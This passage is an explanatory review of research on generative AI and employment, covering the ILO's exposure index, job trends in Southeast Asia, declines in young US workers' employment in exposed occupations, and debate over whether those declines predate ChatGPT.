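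This is weak evidence for the index, though. Countries with high scores are mostly rich and have many office workers, so they would probably use more AI anyway. When the researchers added national income and the white-collar share of employment to their model, the exposure scores barely improved its predictions. The usage figures also include private use, which may be unrelated to a person's occupation.

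Exposure scores match actual AI use less closely when the comparison is between occupations, which is a harder test. In its July 2026 brief on Southeast Asia, the ILO looked at what people in six countries used Claude for during one week in February. Computing tasks were the most common, followed by education. Office and administrative support made up a fairly small share, although clerical jobs dominate Gradient 4, the most exposed band.

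The ILO warns that one company's data may not be representative. Clerks might use a different chatbot, or AI features built into their employer's office software. Anthropic also sorts conversations by task, not by the user's job title, so a clerk who asks for a spreadsheet macro may be counted under computing. But the low figure could also be accurate, because many clerks can't decide to bring new software into their work.

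Survey data do not rely on one company. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024, using an exposure measure based on *GPTs are GPTs* instead of the ILO's. Only 12% of workers used generative AI at work, but those in more exposed occupations were much more likely to do so. The link was stronger for graduates, for people whose work involves a lot of analysis and for those with a say in how their workplace is run. Women used AI less than men, and the gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations. So the women whom the ILO's index rates as more exposed may be using the technology less.

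Employers also differ widely in whether they use AI. In Singapore, 42.2% of employment is exposed, the highest share in Southeast Asia. But in a government survey of 2,560 private workplaces in early 2026, cited by the ILO, 71.5% of firms had not begun to adopt AI and 3.8% had integrated it into their core business. Among firms with more than 500 employees, 76.4% had adopted it, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably much higher than the share of firms that use it.

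### Exposed jobs in Southeast Asia

The ILO's brief also contains the most direct check on employment, because it uses the index's own gradients. It tracks the number of people working in Gradients 1 to 4 across the region:

| Year | Workers in exposed jobs | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 66 million | 20.9% |
| 2022 | 74 million | 22.2% |
| 2025 | 80 million | 22.9% |

These totals imply growth of about 2.3% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 2.6% a year afterwards. Growth in Gradient 4 slowed after 2022, but these jobs' share of total employment still rose.

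In two of the three countries that the ILO examined separately, the Philippines and Thailand, employment in Gradient 4 jobs fell more steeply among workers aged 15 to 24 than in the workforce as a whole between 2022 and 2024, and young people's clerical employment fell sharply. In Viet Nam, the third country, youth employment in Gradient 4 jobs kept growing. Young people who did not get these jobs don't seem to have ended up unemployed. Thailand's youth unemployment rate fell from 5.1% to 4.6% over the same two years, and the Philippine rate stayed at 6.9% between 2022 and 2023.

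The ILO says none of this can establish cause. The number of exposed jobs was already growing before ChatGPT as the region's economies shifted towards services and office work, and AI could have slowed that growth without reversing it. For example, if exposed employment would have reached 82 million by 2025 without AI, AI would have reduced it by two million jobs even though the total rose by six million. The brief doesn't estimate what would have happened without AI, so it can't rule this out.

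The youth figures have the same problem. Young Filipinos and Thais may have stayed in education longer or moved into other occupations, and employers may have cut entry-level hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. The pattern across countries isn't clear evidence that AI was the cause either, because Viet Nam had no such decline even though it was one of the two countries in the region where AI use grew fastest in 2025.

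The Philippine survey series has a break in early 2021 and the Vietnamese one in early 2019, which makes comparisons across those dates unreliable. The latest national surveys in the brief are from 2024, and Indonesia's is from 2023, so at least part of the 2025 total must be an estimate.

The ILO's August 2026 report on youth employment estimates that 5.6 million young people would be affected if 10% of exposed jobs vanished. The 10% in this scenario is an assumption, and the Southeast Asian figures don't support it any more than they support 2% or 20%.

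### Young workers in the United States

American researchers have larger and more recent datasets. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by their scores in *GPTs are GPTs*, not the ILO–NASK index, and divided them into five groups.

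Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample.

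Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. The researchers used Claude data to separate automation from augmentation, and found the declines in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task for them, but not in those where people mostly used it to assist their own work.

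Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. Their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the American economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts this to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. This adjustment rightly removes any trouble graduates had finding work for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI is replacing the kind of work that graduates do, it also removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

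Dominski and colleagues found a similar decline in the Current Population Survey, the official monthly survey of American households. They compared changes in employment with how much each occupation's score on their own exposure measure rose as AI improved. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise in exposure on their 100-point scale. Total employment in these occupations did not fall significantly, and college graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in them. They found no such pattern in the same comparison for 2017 to 2022.

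The decline came mostly from office and customer service jobs and from young people without a college degree. Programmers and other technical workers contributed little. This pattern fits the ILO's ranking, which puts clerical work at the top, better than the popular story about computer science graduates. It also resembles the fall in young people's clerical employment in the Philippines and Thailand, though the two studies use different measures.

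Unemployment among recent graduates shows no sign of a crisis either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers, using the same household survey. They found no jump in graduates' unemployment and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The rate is almost two percentage points higher if it includes people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. These findings are compatible with the fall in hiring for exposed jobs, since someone who can't find office work may take another kind of job.

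### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Most attempts to identify AI's effect compare more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. This works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI.

Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, applied this design to 285 million American job postings from 2018 to mid-2025. Among occupations with similar overall exposure, postings for the half in which AI is more likely to substitute for workers fell by an average of 12% relative to the other half. The effect grew from 6% in the first year to 18% by the third, and reached 40% in administrative support. The abstract doesn't name the source of the scores, so the result can't serve as a test of the ILO–NASK index.

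One would expect this kind of growth as a technology spreads. But the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) used postings from the same data company, Lightcast, and reached a different conclusion. It measured exposure with an Anthropic index that combines what AI could do with what people use Claude for. Postings for more exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the fall began before 2022, did not speed up after ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023. Postings for junior roles in exposed occupations did not fall more than those for senior ones.

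The two studies sort occupations differently, so both results could be correct. Work that AI can take over may have suffered even if exposed work in general did not. But Liu and colleagues don't report in their abstract whether their two groups were moving in parallel before ChatGPT. If they weren't, some of the 12% reflects a trend that began before ChatGPT.

Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior postings in exposed occupations fell considerably more than senior ones after ChatGPT's release. But the gap had opened in 2021–22, showed no break at the release and disappeared once they accounted for how suitable the occupations were for remote work. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore mislead by attributing an older trend to AI.

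*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for an earlier start. It uses American unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group were to be claiming benefits. Its main exposure measure is again the one from *GPTs are GPTs*, and several others gave similar results. In exposed occupations, the risk of claiming benefits began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and stabilised afterwards.

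They suggest several other causes. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies were reversing a pandemic hiring boom, and a tax change made software developers more expensive to employ. When their model leaves out interest rates, exposure appears to have a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT's release. That effect is no longer significant once the model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

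New graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Even before ChatGPT came out, the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start highly exposed jobs. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market for new graduates had weakened more generally.

A generally weak job market for graduates doesn't explain why Dominski and colleagues found the largest declines among young people without degrees. Interest rates don't fully explain the American results either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap after accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Dominski and colleagues also found a larger decline over three-year periods ending in 2026 (about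 8%) than over those ending in 2025 (3% to 5%).

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. The jobs that AI can assist with are often desk jobs that people can do from home, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate. When Dominski and colleagues controlled for how common remote work was in each occupation and how that had changed, their estimate shrank by up to half. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work.

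Because the decline started before ChatGPT's release, it isn't safe to attribute the whole 19% to AI. But the later widening makes it unlikely that the events of 2022 explain the whole decline, and AI may have contributed to that widening.

### Workplaces that adopted AI

Another approach is to compare people and firms that use AI with those that don't, instead of relying on exposure scores. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots, at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in late 2023 and 2024. They did not use the ILO–NASK index to choose the occupations. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how both changed for adopters and non-adopters.

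Most employers encouraged chatbot use and many workers reported productivity gains, but neither earnings nor hours changed measurably. The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), rules out effects larger than 2%. The work itself did change, as employers introduced new tasks such as overseeing AI and integrating it into their systems. Workers who adopted chatbots also tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few did so to affect average earnings.

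An average effect below 2% could still include a serious problem for young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American payroll sample. At a workplace with that age mix, employing 19% fewer of them would reduce total hours by less than 2%, which is too little for the Danish study to rule out. The separate results for early-career jobs are therefore more informative. According to the University of Chicago's summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, neither these jobs nor intensive users of AI showed an effect. Dominski and colleagues cite three other studies of Nordic administrative data that also found little effect on young workers.

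US evidence on firms that adopt AI is mixed. In *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) found no fall in total job postings at firms or in industries that had adopted more AI, but they caution that totals can conceal losses in particular occupations. Frank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that firms recruiting staff for generative AI projects employed fewer junior workers, relative to other firms, from 2023 onwards. However, firms that chose to adopt AI may have had other reasons to hire differently.

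The evidence on pay is thinner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American employers had changed how many young workers they employed but not those workers' base pay. In the LinkedIn data, the extra pay that new graduates got for entering a more exposed occupation shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release. However, those salaries are estimates from a data company's model, while the ADP figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used come from actual payrolls.

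AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks with less supervision, became common at work in January 2026, and most of these studies end before then. The Danish results cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues' unemployment records stop in October 2025. The payroll data and Dominski and colleagues' sample run to June 2026, so they include only about six months of widespread agent use. Fairlie and Wu's data run to August and include about eight.
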